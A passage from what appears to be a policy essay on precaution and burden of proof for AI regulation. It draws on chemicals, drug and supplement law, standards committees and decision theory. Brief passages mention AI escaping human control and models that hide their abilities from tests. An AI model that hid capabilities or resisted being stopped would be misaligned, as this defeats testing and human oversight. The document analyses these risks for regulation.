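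**Permanent loss of control.** Some researchers argue that an AI system far more capable than people could pursue goals nobody intended and prevent anyone from stopping it. The dispute is over whether this harm is conjecture, the ladder's bottom rung, or plausible, the middle one. Those who call it conjecture can point out that nobody has observed it and that experts' estimates of its probability, like Lucier's figure, are informed opinions not backed by a study of the specific danger. Those who call it plausible can reply that "theoretical uncertainty" in EC-Hormones meant the doubt that remains about every substance, whereas they describe a particular mechanism and can test parts of it.

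The second group is right about what the phrase meant, but the EU court also required some scientific verification, and so far experiments have verified only parts of the argument. The whole scenario is therefore hard to place above the bottom rung, though several of its components, including models that hide their abilities, are already on the middle one. A regulator could defend a provisional rule requiring developers to test for those components much more easily than a ban that depends on the whole argument being right.

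## What happened when the burden of proof was moved

A provisional rule requiring AI developers to test for these components would move part of the burden of proof onto the developers. Legislatures have moved that burden before, sometimes onto the company selling a product and sometimes onto the regulator seeking to restrict it. Budgets, courts and products were changing at the same time, so none of these changes was a controlled experiment, but some of the results are lopsided enough to be informative.

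### American chemicals after 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals, but let companies go on selling the approximately 62,000 already on the market. EPA could restrict a chemical only if it showed that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". It could make a company test a chemical only by issuing a formal rule. For that it needed grounds to think that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people came into contact with it, so it often had to have some data on a chemical before it could require testing.

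*Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that EPA had made companies test fewer than 200 of these chemicals, or about 0.3%. EPA restricted even fewer. In 1994 GAO counted five existing chemicals that EPA had regulated as unreasonable risks, and in 2009 the count was still five.

Makers of new chemicals had to notify EPA 90 days before production but did not have to run any tests first, and they could go ahead if EPA did nothing. GAO found in 2005 that most companies did not test voluntarily, so EPA estimated a new chemical's toxicity from molecules with a similar structure. Companies that did test had to hand over the results, which gave them a reason not to test.

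These counts do not show how many of the untested chemicals are harmful. Perhaps most are not, but the law gave nobody both the duty and the means to find out.

The dangers of asbestos, by contrast, were well known. In 1989 EPA banned almost all products containing it. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million. In 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

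The judges did not doubt that asbestos causes cancer. But the act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not worked through the options in between. It also had not properly assessed whether the substitutes were safer. The court remarked that EPA expected its bans on asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings to save fewer than half as many Americans as would die from swallowing toothpicks.

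The evidence that asbestos is dangerous was on the top rung of the trade-law ladder, yet EPA still lost its case for a ban. It had proved the risk, but it also had to show that no milder measure would be enough.

### The 2016 reform

When Congress rewrote the act in 2016, it dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and let EPA order tests without first issuing a rule. According to a later GAO summary, the rewrite also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with ten, and required EPA to make a formal determination before anyone could manufacture a new one. This reversed the default for new chemicals, since companies can no longer make them just because EPA has not objected. EPA still has to prove the risk of existing chemicals.

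In 2024, EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American industry still imported. Chemical companies argued that the rule went too far, a union and public health groups that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that none of the challengers had standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to sue. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. But because the court never considered EPA's evidence, the case does not show that the reform made bans easier to defend.

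Another ruling suggests that they are still hard to defend. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by "substantial evidence". *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson 2026) describes that test as stricter than the usual one in American administrative law. The reform removed one of EPA's two burdens, but EPA must still meet a demanding standard of proof for the other.

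Companies with new chemicals now complain about delay. Manufacturing Dive reports that EPA's reviews have run past the 90-day limit and that trade groups are urging Congress to change the law again. Staffing is part of the reason. GAO warned in 2023 that EPA would keep struggling to hire and keep the staff it needed to meet its deadlines. EPA's authority to charge companies fees under the act lasts only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). If a regulator has to approve every product but cannot hire enough reviewers, even applicants with good evidence have to wait.

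### "No data, no market" in Europe

The EU adopted REACH, its regulation on chemicals, in 2006. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, which compares REACH with TSCA, found that REACH generally puts the burden on chemical companies, whereas TSCA put it on EPA. Under REACH's principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger volumes.

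Companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on volume, to register chemicals already on sale, and could keep selling them in the meantime. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Under its earlier rules, the EU had left about 100,000 older chemicals on the market and selected only about 140 of them for priority review. REACH produced far more information than either TSCA or the old European system, although a registration can rely on data from similar substances instead of new tests.

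REACH gave companies a burden of production, and many of them met it with poor evidence. A company can sell a substance once its file is complete, before anyone has checked whether the data are good. The EU's chemicals agency at first had to check only 5% of the files, and the EU raised that target to 20% in 2020. German government scientists who screened files for high-volume chemicals reported in 2018 that roughly a third failed at least one requirement. Most such chemicals stay on sale while the agency and the company correspond about the gaps.

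Registration leaves the burden of persuasion with the authority, which must show that a registered chemical's risk is unacceptable before restricting it. Making that case usually takes years. Only "authorisation", a procedure for a short list of especially dangerous substances, fully reverses the burden. A company that wants to keep using one of these substances must show that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

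EU courts have enforced the applicant's burden of proof. In 2016 the Commission authorised two lead-based pigments, mainly for paint and plastics, although it was still unsure whether safer alternatives were suitable. Sweden challenged the decision and won in 2019, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2021. If doubt about the alternatives remains after all the evidence is considered, the applicant loses. But a company that applies on time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so delay can benefit the company even when it carries the burden.

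REACH's effect on people's health is much harder to measure. Many of the diseases take decades to appear, and other laws reduced exposure to some of the same chemicals over the same years.

### Medicines and supplements

Since 1938, drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug in the United States. Under the original law, they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a set time. In 1962, Congress required them to also prove, with well-controlled studies, that the drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval.

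Congress applied the new test to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31%, not effective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades. "Not effective" meant that the maker lacked good evidence, so a few of these drugs may have worked. Still, the market alone had not separated the useful drugs from the useless ones.

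The 1962 law led to fewer new drugs and delayed others. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He attributed the whole decline to the law, but the decline had started before 1962, and other countries had one too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed such a law. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The difference between the countries is a better guide to the law's effect, though the comparison covers only two countries.

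The patients who suffered from the wait are even harder to count. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The wait therefore also spared American patients that harm.

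Some of the delay had little to do with who carried the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Typical review times fell by roughly half over the following decade, even though companies still had to prove their drugs worked.

In 1994, by contrast, Congress put the burden of proving that a dietary supplement, such as a vitamin or herbal pill, is unsafe on the government. The FDA must meet that burden to remove a supplement as unsafe, and sellers do not have to prove that their supplements work. Makers of new ingredients must notify the FDA and give reasons to expect that the ingredients are safe, but ingredients already on sale in 1994 are exempt, like the 62,000 chemicals. The market grew from about 4,000 products to more than 50,000 by 2019.

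Ephedra, a herbal stimulant people took to lose weight, was a test of this arrangement. The FDA proposed limits in 1997, dropped much of the proposal in 2000 after critics attacked its evidence, and banned ephedra only in 2004. Metabolife, a large seller, had collected more than 14,000 health complaints from customers but did not give them to the FDA until 2002. A judge lifted the ban for low doses in 2005, and an appeals court restored it the next year.

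The comparison between drugs and supplements shows that a regulator that has to prove harm can spend seven years on one product while the seller holds much of the evidence. That is not enough to conclude that supplements need the same rule as drugs, because most supplements are milder than most drugs, and a drug-style trial for each of 50,000 products would cost far more than many of them earn.

### How many alarms were false?

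Asking companies for proof can also keep harmless products off the market. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a review for the European Environment Agency, looked at how often governments had acted against dangers that did not exist. It drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

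The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile 88 cases that somebody had called needless precaution. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk was not real.

Four cases passed:

- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and some died or fell ill because of it.
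- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people.
- The FDA was slow to permit food irradiation, which kills bacteria.
- In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize in case a blight returned as badly as the year before.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. In most of the others, there was no regulation, the danger was not the one the critics had discussed, or regulators had to choose between two risks. Nitrites in bacon, for example, prevent botulism but can form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites.

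Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their broad conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are accusations, most of them from a handful of authors, rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. Calculating one would require a list of the rules that governments adopted, including those nobody complained about.

The definition also puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an alarm was false. They must show with high confidence that there was no harm, and unsettled cases are not counted as false alarms. If half the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had regulated them, the count of false alarms would rise from four to nearly 20.

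Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the earlier study for treating uncertain risks as real. He argued that it sometimes mistook regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions for true values and statistical associations for proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but stand by the finding that genuine false alarms are rare in the literature.

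Two of the four genuine cases, the vaccinations and the maize, had nothing to do with making a company prove that its product was safe. Mistakes of that kind may also be harder to spot, because when a regulator keeps a harmless product off the market, nobody gains the experience of using it that would show it is safe. Saccharin and irradiation are partial exceptions, since controversy made them two of the most heavily tested hazards ever.

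### Waiting for consensus

Standards bodies have mostly left the burden of proof on whoever proposes a standard, so they offer no before-and-after comparison. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) studies something close to one. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF kept the same consensus rule while the internet became commercial and companies had more and more to gain from standards that suited them.

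Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts in 249 working groups. For each group he measured the share of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared proposed standards with informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review but lack the IETF's endorsement, so companies should have less reason to fight over them.

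Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Other estimates ranged from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was largest for the types of protocol whose technology was changing fastest.

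The comparison assumes that documents without an endorsement cause little dispute. Yet the ML-KEM draft was also informational, and it went through three last calls and several appeals. If Simcoe's sample included fights like that one, his estimate of the delay is probably too low.

His data do not show whether the extra months produced better standards. In earlier drafts of the study, he found that slower standards were cited more, but important standards are probably both cited more and argued over more. He also did not measure how much the delay harmed the public.

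*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012) offers a theory of why waiting might help. In its model, two companies each propose a standard, and each knows only how good its own proposal is. They cannot compromise or pay each other, so they argue until one gives up, which economists call a war of attrition. The company with the better proposal gains more from winning and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins.

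The price is delay. A company whose proposal has quality *q* gives up at time

*t*(*q*) = (*v* ÷ *r*) × ln(*μ* ÷ *K*(*q*)).

Here *r* is the rate at which the companies discount the future, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than *q*. The vested interest, *v*, is how much more the winner gets than the loser, as a fraction of the loser's payoff. If their payoffs are equal, *v* is zero and the weaker side gives up at once.

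Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then *μ* ÷ *K*(*q*) equals 1 ÷ (1 − *q*²). If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.8, the winner gets twice as much as the loser, and the discount rate is 10% a year, the argument lasts about ten years. If the winner gets only 10% more than the loser, it lasts about one year.

The alternative is to toss a coin at the start, which causes no delay but picks the worse proposal half the time. On the same assumptions, the average quality of the result, discounted for delay, is as follows:

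| Winner's payoff | War of attrition | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the loser's | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Twice the loser's | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Three times the loser's | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Waiting for consensus works better than tossing a coin when the companies have little at stake beyond the quality of the standard, but worse when they have a lot else at stake. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral participant who breaks the deadlock can do better than both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better.

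The model assumes that both companies prefer either standard to none. A developer that opposes any outside testing of its AI models prefers having no standard, so it never has a reason to give up. The model also attributes patience entirely to quality, but a large company may hold out longer because it can afford to.

### A technology that changes within months

The TSCA exemption did lasting damage because industrial chemicals stay on the market for decades, and companies kept selling the exempt ones. AI developers often replace a model within a year, so an exemption for models already on the market would matter less each year as developers retired them, except for models whose weights anyone can download and keep. But the exemption would matter a great deal if a developer could call each update a version of an exempt model.

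The experience of regulators who had to prove harm product by product probably applies best to AI. The EPA spent years preparing its asbestos ban and then lost it, and the FDA took seven years to ban ephedra. In that time, a developer would have replaced an AI model several times.

A burden of proof on the developer is also harder to bear when products are replaced quickly. A 90-day review is trivial for a chemical that will sell for 40 years, but it takes up half the life of a model that its developer replaces after six months. The effect of the burden therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator has enough reviewers, and on whether the developer can release the model if they miss the deadline. Experience with REACH suggests that someone would also have to check the developer's evidence before release, because a correction two years later would be useless.

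Simcoe's figure of 7.8 days should not carry over to AI committees, which have different members and rules. The effect might still run in the same direction, since he found the longest delays where technology moved fastest and companies had the most to protect.

We can infer little about AI from the false-alarm count. The United States did not drop the saccharin warning until 2000, but saccharin itself had not changed in the meantime. An AI model that a regulator wrongly held back would be obsolete long before anyone cleared it, so a review like Hansen and Tickner's might never count the mistake. The loss might also be smaller if the developer could soon release a successor with better evidence.

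## When a severe but uncertain harm justifies precaution

When wrongly releasing an AI model could do far more harm than wrongly holding it back, it can make sense to guard against a danger that probably isn't there, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. It is hard to decide how improbable a danger must be before it is reasonable to ignore, since almost any action could conceivably end in disaster.

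### The break-even probability

Suppose a developer can release a model to everybody at once, or can first pay for a safeguard, such as a gradual release with close monitoring. The safeguard costs *C*. If the model is dangerous, it does harm worth *H*, and the safeguard averts a fraction *e* of that harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguard averts harm worth *p* × *e* × *H* on average. It is worth having when this exceeds its cost, which means when

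*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*).

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the safeguard costs $2 billion and would avert half of a $10 trillion harm, which is a little under a tenth of the world's yearly output. The safeguard is worth paying for if the probability of harm is above $2 billion ÷ $5 trillion, or 0.04%. It therefore passes even if the model is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

So the people proposing the safeguard only have to show that the chance of danger is above one in 2,500, not that the model is dangerous. A committee could still ask whether the evidence, on balance, supports this much weaker claim. That would let it be very cautious while keeping an ordinary standard of proof.

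The developer's own cost-benefit calculation may give a different result. A company worth $50 billion would be bankrupt whether the damage was $10 trillion or $5 trillion, so halving the damage would save it nothing. If it counted only its own losses, it would never buy this safeguard.

### A clean test result

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, and a laboratory tests it. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Ten thousand such models would divide like this:

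| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 9,425 models with a clean result, 20 (0.21%) are dangerous. This is about five times the threshold, so the safeguard is still worth having. The test catches 80% of dangerous models, so a clean result reduces the chance of danger from 1% to about a fifth of that. To reduce it to the 0.04% threshold, a twenty-fifth of 1%, the test would have to miss fewer than about 4% of dangerous models. Only 80 of the 575 models it flags, about one in seven, are dangerous.

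Repeating the test might help. If the errors were independent, two clean results would reduce the chance to 0.045%, just above the threshold, and three would reduce it to 0.009%. But a model that hid its abilities from one test would probably hide them from the next, so three clean results might be little stronger evidence than one.

In this example the clean result doesn't change the decision, because the chance of danger is above the threshold both before and after the test. It would change the decision at a higher total cost, such as $17 billion, mostly from what users lose by waiting. The threshold would then be 0.34%, and the developer should use the safeguard on an untested model and drop it after a clean result.

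The calculation also assumes that every dangerous model causes the full $10 trillion of harm. If only one in ten did and the rest caused none, the chance of harm after a clean result would be 0.02%, and even the $2 billion safeguard would not be worth buying. Nobody has measured that proportion for a new technology.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Solum uses "ignorance" for situations where nobody knows the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *'We simply do not know'* mentions artificial intelligence as a possible case.

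A rough estimate of the initial chance of danger is sometimes enough to decide on a precaution. For the $2 billion safeguard, the chance of danger stays above the threshold after a clean test if it started above about 0.19%. People who put the initial chance at 0.5% and at 5% can therefore agree to buy the safeguard. But if the initial chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, the chance after a clean test could be anywhere from 0.002% to 1.1%. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the formula can't settle the decision.

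Two other rules need no probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows that the two rules can disagree, using an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the worst case is a loss of 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours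 adding it.

The same thing can happen with an AI safeguard. Suppose the safeguard has an even chance of preventing all the harm and an even chance of preventing none. The losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Model is safe | Dangerous, and safeguard would work | Dangerous, and safeguard would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Safeguard | 2 | 2 | 10,002 |

Maximin favours releasing the model without the safeguard, because the worst case is $2 billion worse with the safeguard. Minimax regret favours using the safeguard, because the largest possible regret is a wasted $2 billion with it and nearly $10 trillion without it. If the safeguard instead reliably halved the damage, both rules would favour it, although the expected cost is the same for both kinds of safeguard.

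Hansson accepts maximin's advice about the lake and thinks it is the precautionary choice, because adding the chemical could make things worse. Maximin's advice is harder to accept for the AI safeguard. Few people would call it cautious to refuse an even chance of preventing a $10 trillion disaster because the attempt might waste $2 billion. Minimax regret gives better advice in this case, but like maximin, it gives the same advice whether the chance of danger is one in ten or one in a trillion.

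### The Wingspread Statement

Many people who distrust such calculations prefer a precautionary principle. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, an American conference centre, and agreed on one of the best-known versions. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text, which has five parts:

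1. An activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment.
2. Science has not fully established some of the causes and effects.
3. People should take precautionary measures anyway.
4. The proponent of the activity, and not the public, should bear the burden of proof.
5. The process must be open and democratic, include the people affected, and examine every alternative, including no action.

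The "proponent of an activity" is the developer, not whoever proposes the rule, so the statement does not settle who must persuade a committee to adopt a testing clause.

It also sets no standard of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent only has to show safety up to some threshold. Critics have often assumed that the proponent must prove absolute safety, which nobody can do, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. In the worked example, the developer would have to show that the chance of danger was below 0.04%, and its clean test result would not be enough to show that.

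In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) find nearly every other part of the principle vague as well. If the slightest hint of danger counts as a threat, the principle applies to somebody using a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden. If a threat requires solid evidence, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. The principle also doesn't specify how much precaution is enough or who pays for it, and it gives no guidance when health and the environment conflict. Genetically modified crops, for instance, might relieve hunger but harm wildlife. Turner and Hartzell conclude that nobody can make the principle more precise without making it less plausible.

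The 1992 Rio Declaration asks only that governments not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Turner and Hartzell observe that people who take no precautions still comply, as long as they don't give uncertainty as their reason. A company could, for example, say instead that the safeguard costs too much.

Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, suggests sharing the burden of proof. Whoever wants to restrict an activity would present some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm, and whoever proposes the activity would have to supply certain information about it. This fits AI better than the Wingspread version, because outsiders can often describe how a model might do harm but cannot inspect it. Arcuri adds that a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may choose not to collect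 evidence, as American chemical companies had reason to do under the 1976 act.

### When a precaution fails its own test

The philosopher Neil Manson divides every precautionary principle into a kind of damage, a level of knowledge and a remedy. The most extreme version, which he calls the catastrophe principle, applies whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. His objection to it, as Turner and Hartzell summarise it, comes from the debate over Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring endless suffering. But for all anyone knows, God might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of prudence. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe.

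A ban on powerful AI models could conceivably leave the world without a drug it needs in a future pandemic. The catastrophe principle would then recommend precaution against both the models and the ban.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) similarly rejects strong versions of the principle in general because they lead "in no directions at all". Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a principle that forbids every risk would rule out both.

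Alan Randall, an economist who defends precaution, replies that Sunstein is attacking a principle hardly anyone holds. He argues that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. His reply is fair and deals with trivial risks, but it doesn't help when both choices carry a serious risk.

Some defenders would apply the principle only above a minimum level of evidence. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. This would exclude the conjectures in Manson's argument, much as EU courts exclude "purely hypothetical" risks. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the contradiction returns whenever the harm caused by the precaution also meets the requirement.

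Another reply is to consider a precaution only in relation to the danger it is meant to prevent. Per Sandin gives the example of a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection. He argues that the drug counts as a precaution against infection, and that the resistant bacteria it might encourage are a separate matter. Steel rejects this, and he is surely right. Someone deciding how hospitals should use antibiotics has good reason to consider resistance, just as someone writing an AI testing rule has good reason to ask whether sending models to outside laboratories makes them easier to steal.

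### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), tries to identify the cases where maximin is reasonable. He adapts four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be very insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
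- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The last condition excludes Manson's bare possibilities. The others help explain why maximin looked like a bad rule in the safeguard example. Maximin is for choosing a guaranteed minimum, and a safeguard that might fail doesn't provide one. Even a safeguard that reliably halved the damage would leave a loss of $5 trillion, which is hardly acceptable.

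This limits how useful Gardiner's rule is for AI. Gradual release, monitoring and outside testing reduce the danger without removing it. Withholding a model comes closer to a guarantee, at least against harm from that model, but the second condition is in doubt because the developer cares about the lost gains, and patients might too if the model would speed up medical research.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, nearly every decision rule favours it, so the case gives no guidance for harder ones. Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary because one can treat all the outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the best average result. This method gives the same answer in the cases Gardiner describes and also works in others.

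A defender can reply that assigning equal probabilities means claiming knowledge nobody has. The probabilities also depend on how someone lists the outcomes. If the list is "safe" and "dangerous", the probability of danger is 50%. Splitting "dangerous" into fraud, sabotage and loss of control raises that probability to 75%, although nobody has learned anything.

One could also give the worst cases extra weight while still considering the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) develops versions of this approach and argues that a dislike of risk supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. This approach is closer to how most people buy insurance. They pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one, but there is a limit to what they will pay.

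### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm version

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle, limited to catastrophic harm. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off. But he finds it attractive in any of four situations: when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable; when they are improbable but so bad that preventing them is still worth the cost; when there are "fat tails", so that a very bad outcome is more likely than a merely bad one; and when there is Knightian uncertainty.

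A regulator who can estimate the probabilities doesn't need maximin in the first two cases, and probably not in the third, because expected cost already favours the precaution. The $2 billion safeguard is an example of the second case. Only Knightian uncertainty needs a separate rule, and Sunstein sees a difficulty there if preventing the worst case is very expensive or means giving up very large gains.

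### What people lose by waiting

Those gains are central to the dispute over AI. If a model would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner, the patients who died waiting for it suffered a harm as real as an injury. The break-even formula can include such losses in *C*. Suppose a one-year ban on a model deprives users of benefits worth $300 billion, costs $2 billion to run, and averts the same half of a $10 trillion harm. The threshold is then about 6%, so a 1% chance of danger would justify gradual release but not the ban.

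The philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them, so it is worse for a regulator to cause harm than to deprive people of a benefit. Steel replies that restricting a product is also an action. If the restriction injures someone, the regulator has caused harm, and the stronger duty applies to that harm too. Steel's reply seems right when a patient is denied an existing medicine, but it is less clear when the benefit is only a prediction about what an AI model might discover.

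Catriona McKinnon defends precaution against climate change by comparing worst cases. Unnecessary precautions would waste money that could have done good elsewhere, but failing to take necessary ones could make survival on Earth very difficult. The comparison is persuasive if wasted money is the worst result of caution. That may well be true of a monitoring rule, but the worst result of a long ban on AI research might include deaths that the research would have prevented.

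Decision-makers have a separate reason to wait when one choice is irreversible and better information is on the way. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own in such cases. A government can protect a forest this year and cut it down next year, but it can't do the reverse. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it later, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so it has more reason to wait before publishing weights. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait, and patients can die waiting for a treatment.

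### Steel's proportionality and consistency

Steel tries to keep the precautionary principle from contradicting itself without limiting it to easy cases. His version starts by requiring that decision rules not treat uncertainty as a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. This excludes methods that can't reach a decision without reliable probabilities, so it requires more than the Rio Declaration seems to. A regulator could not keep postponing a decision because the cost-benefit analysis was incomplete.

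The regulator then has to specify a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution. These can vary from case to case, but they must be proportionate to each other. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper precautions among those that pass this test.

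One version of the precautionary principle reads "if there is a plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, stop the activity". Suppose an AI researcher uses it to stop developers from releasing untested models, and proposes that they send each model to an outside laboratory for testing. A thief might plausibly steal a model from the laboratory and use it to cause a catastrophe, so the principle would also prohibit the testing. The researcher could instead propose that the laboratory's staff test the model on the developer's own secure machines. If that left no plausible route to a catastrophic theft, the precaution would be consistent with the principle. The committee should choose the cheapest arrangement that meets this condition.

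Steel goes beyond the reply about a minimum level of evidence by also examining the remedy. The consistency test can exclude drastic measures too. Steel mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which precaution could not justify if every version of the precautionary principle that would have supported the war also recommended against it.

The consistency test is less useful when the harms on both sides are serious and equally well supported. A regulator can then raise the required level of evidence until only one harm meets it, but sometimes neither will. The result also depends a good deal on whether lost benefits count as harms. A long ban on medical AI may fail the test if they do and pass easily if they don't. Steel's framework doesn't settle this choice, but it has the advantage of requiring people to state it openly.

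Randall thinks a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, and that the more evidence it is likely to produce, the less a regulator should need before adopting it. On this view, a testing requirement needs less prior evidence than a ban, even if both cost the same. The WTO's requirement that members do research while a provisional measure is in force rests on similar reasoning.

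### Pascal's mugging

The problem with the break-even formula is that the threshold falls towards zero as the possible harm grows, so people could justify almost any safeguard by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose someone counts the loss of all future generations as a million times worse than the $10 trillion harm. The $2 billion safeguard would then be worth buying even if the chance of danger were one in 2.5 billion.

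Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns this into a dialogue. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His original version is even closer to a precautionary argument, because the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

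Some precautionary rules make the problem worse. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. Every option has some chance of such an outcome, so the rule would leave nothing to choose from.

Pascal could have kept lowering his trust as the promise grew, as he does early in the dialogue. There he sees perhaps a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return 100 livres, and a much lower chance of getting 20,000. But his trust has to fall at least as fast as the promise rises, and once he names a fixed probability, the mugger can just raise the offer. Manson's objection also works here, because a stranger might just as well reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. If nothing makes one story more credible than the other, they cancel out. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the dialogue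 by having a friend tell Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations.

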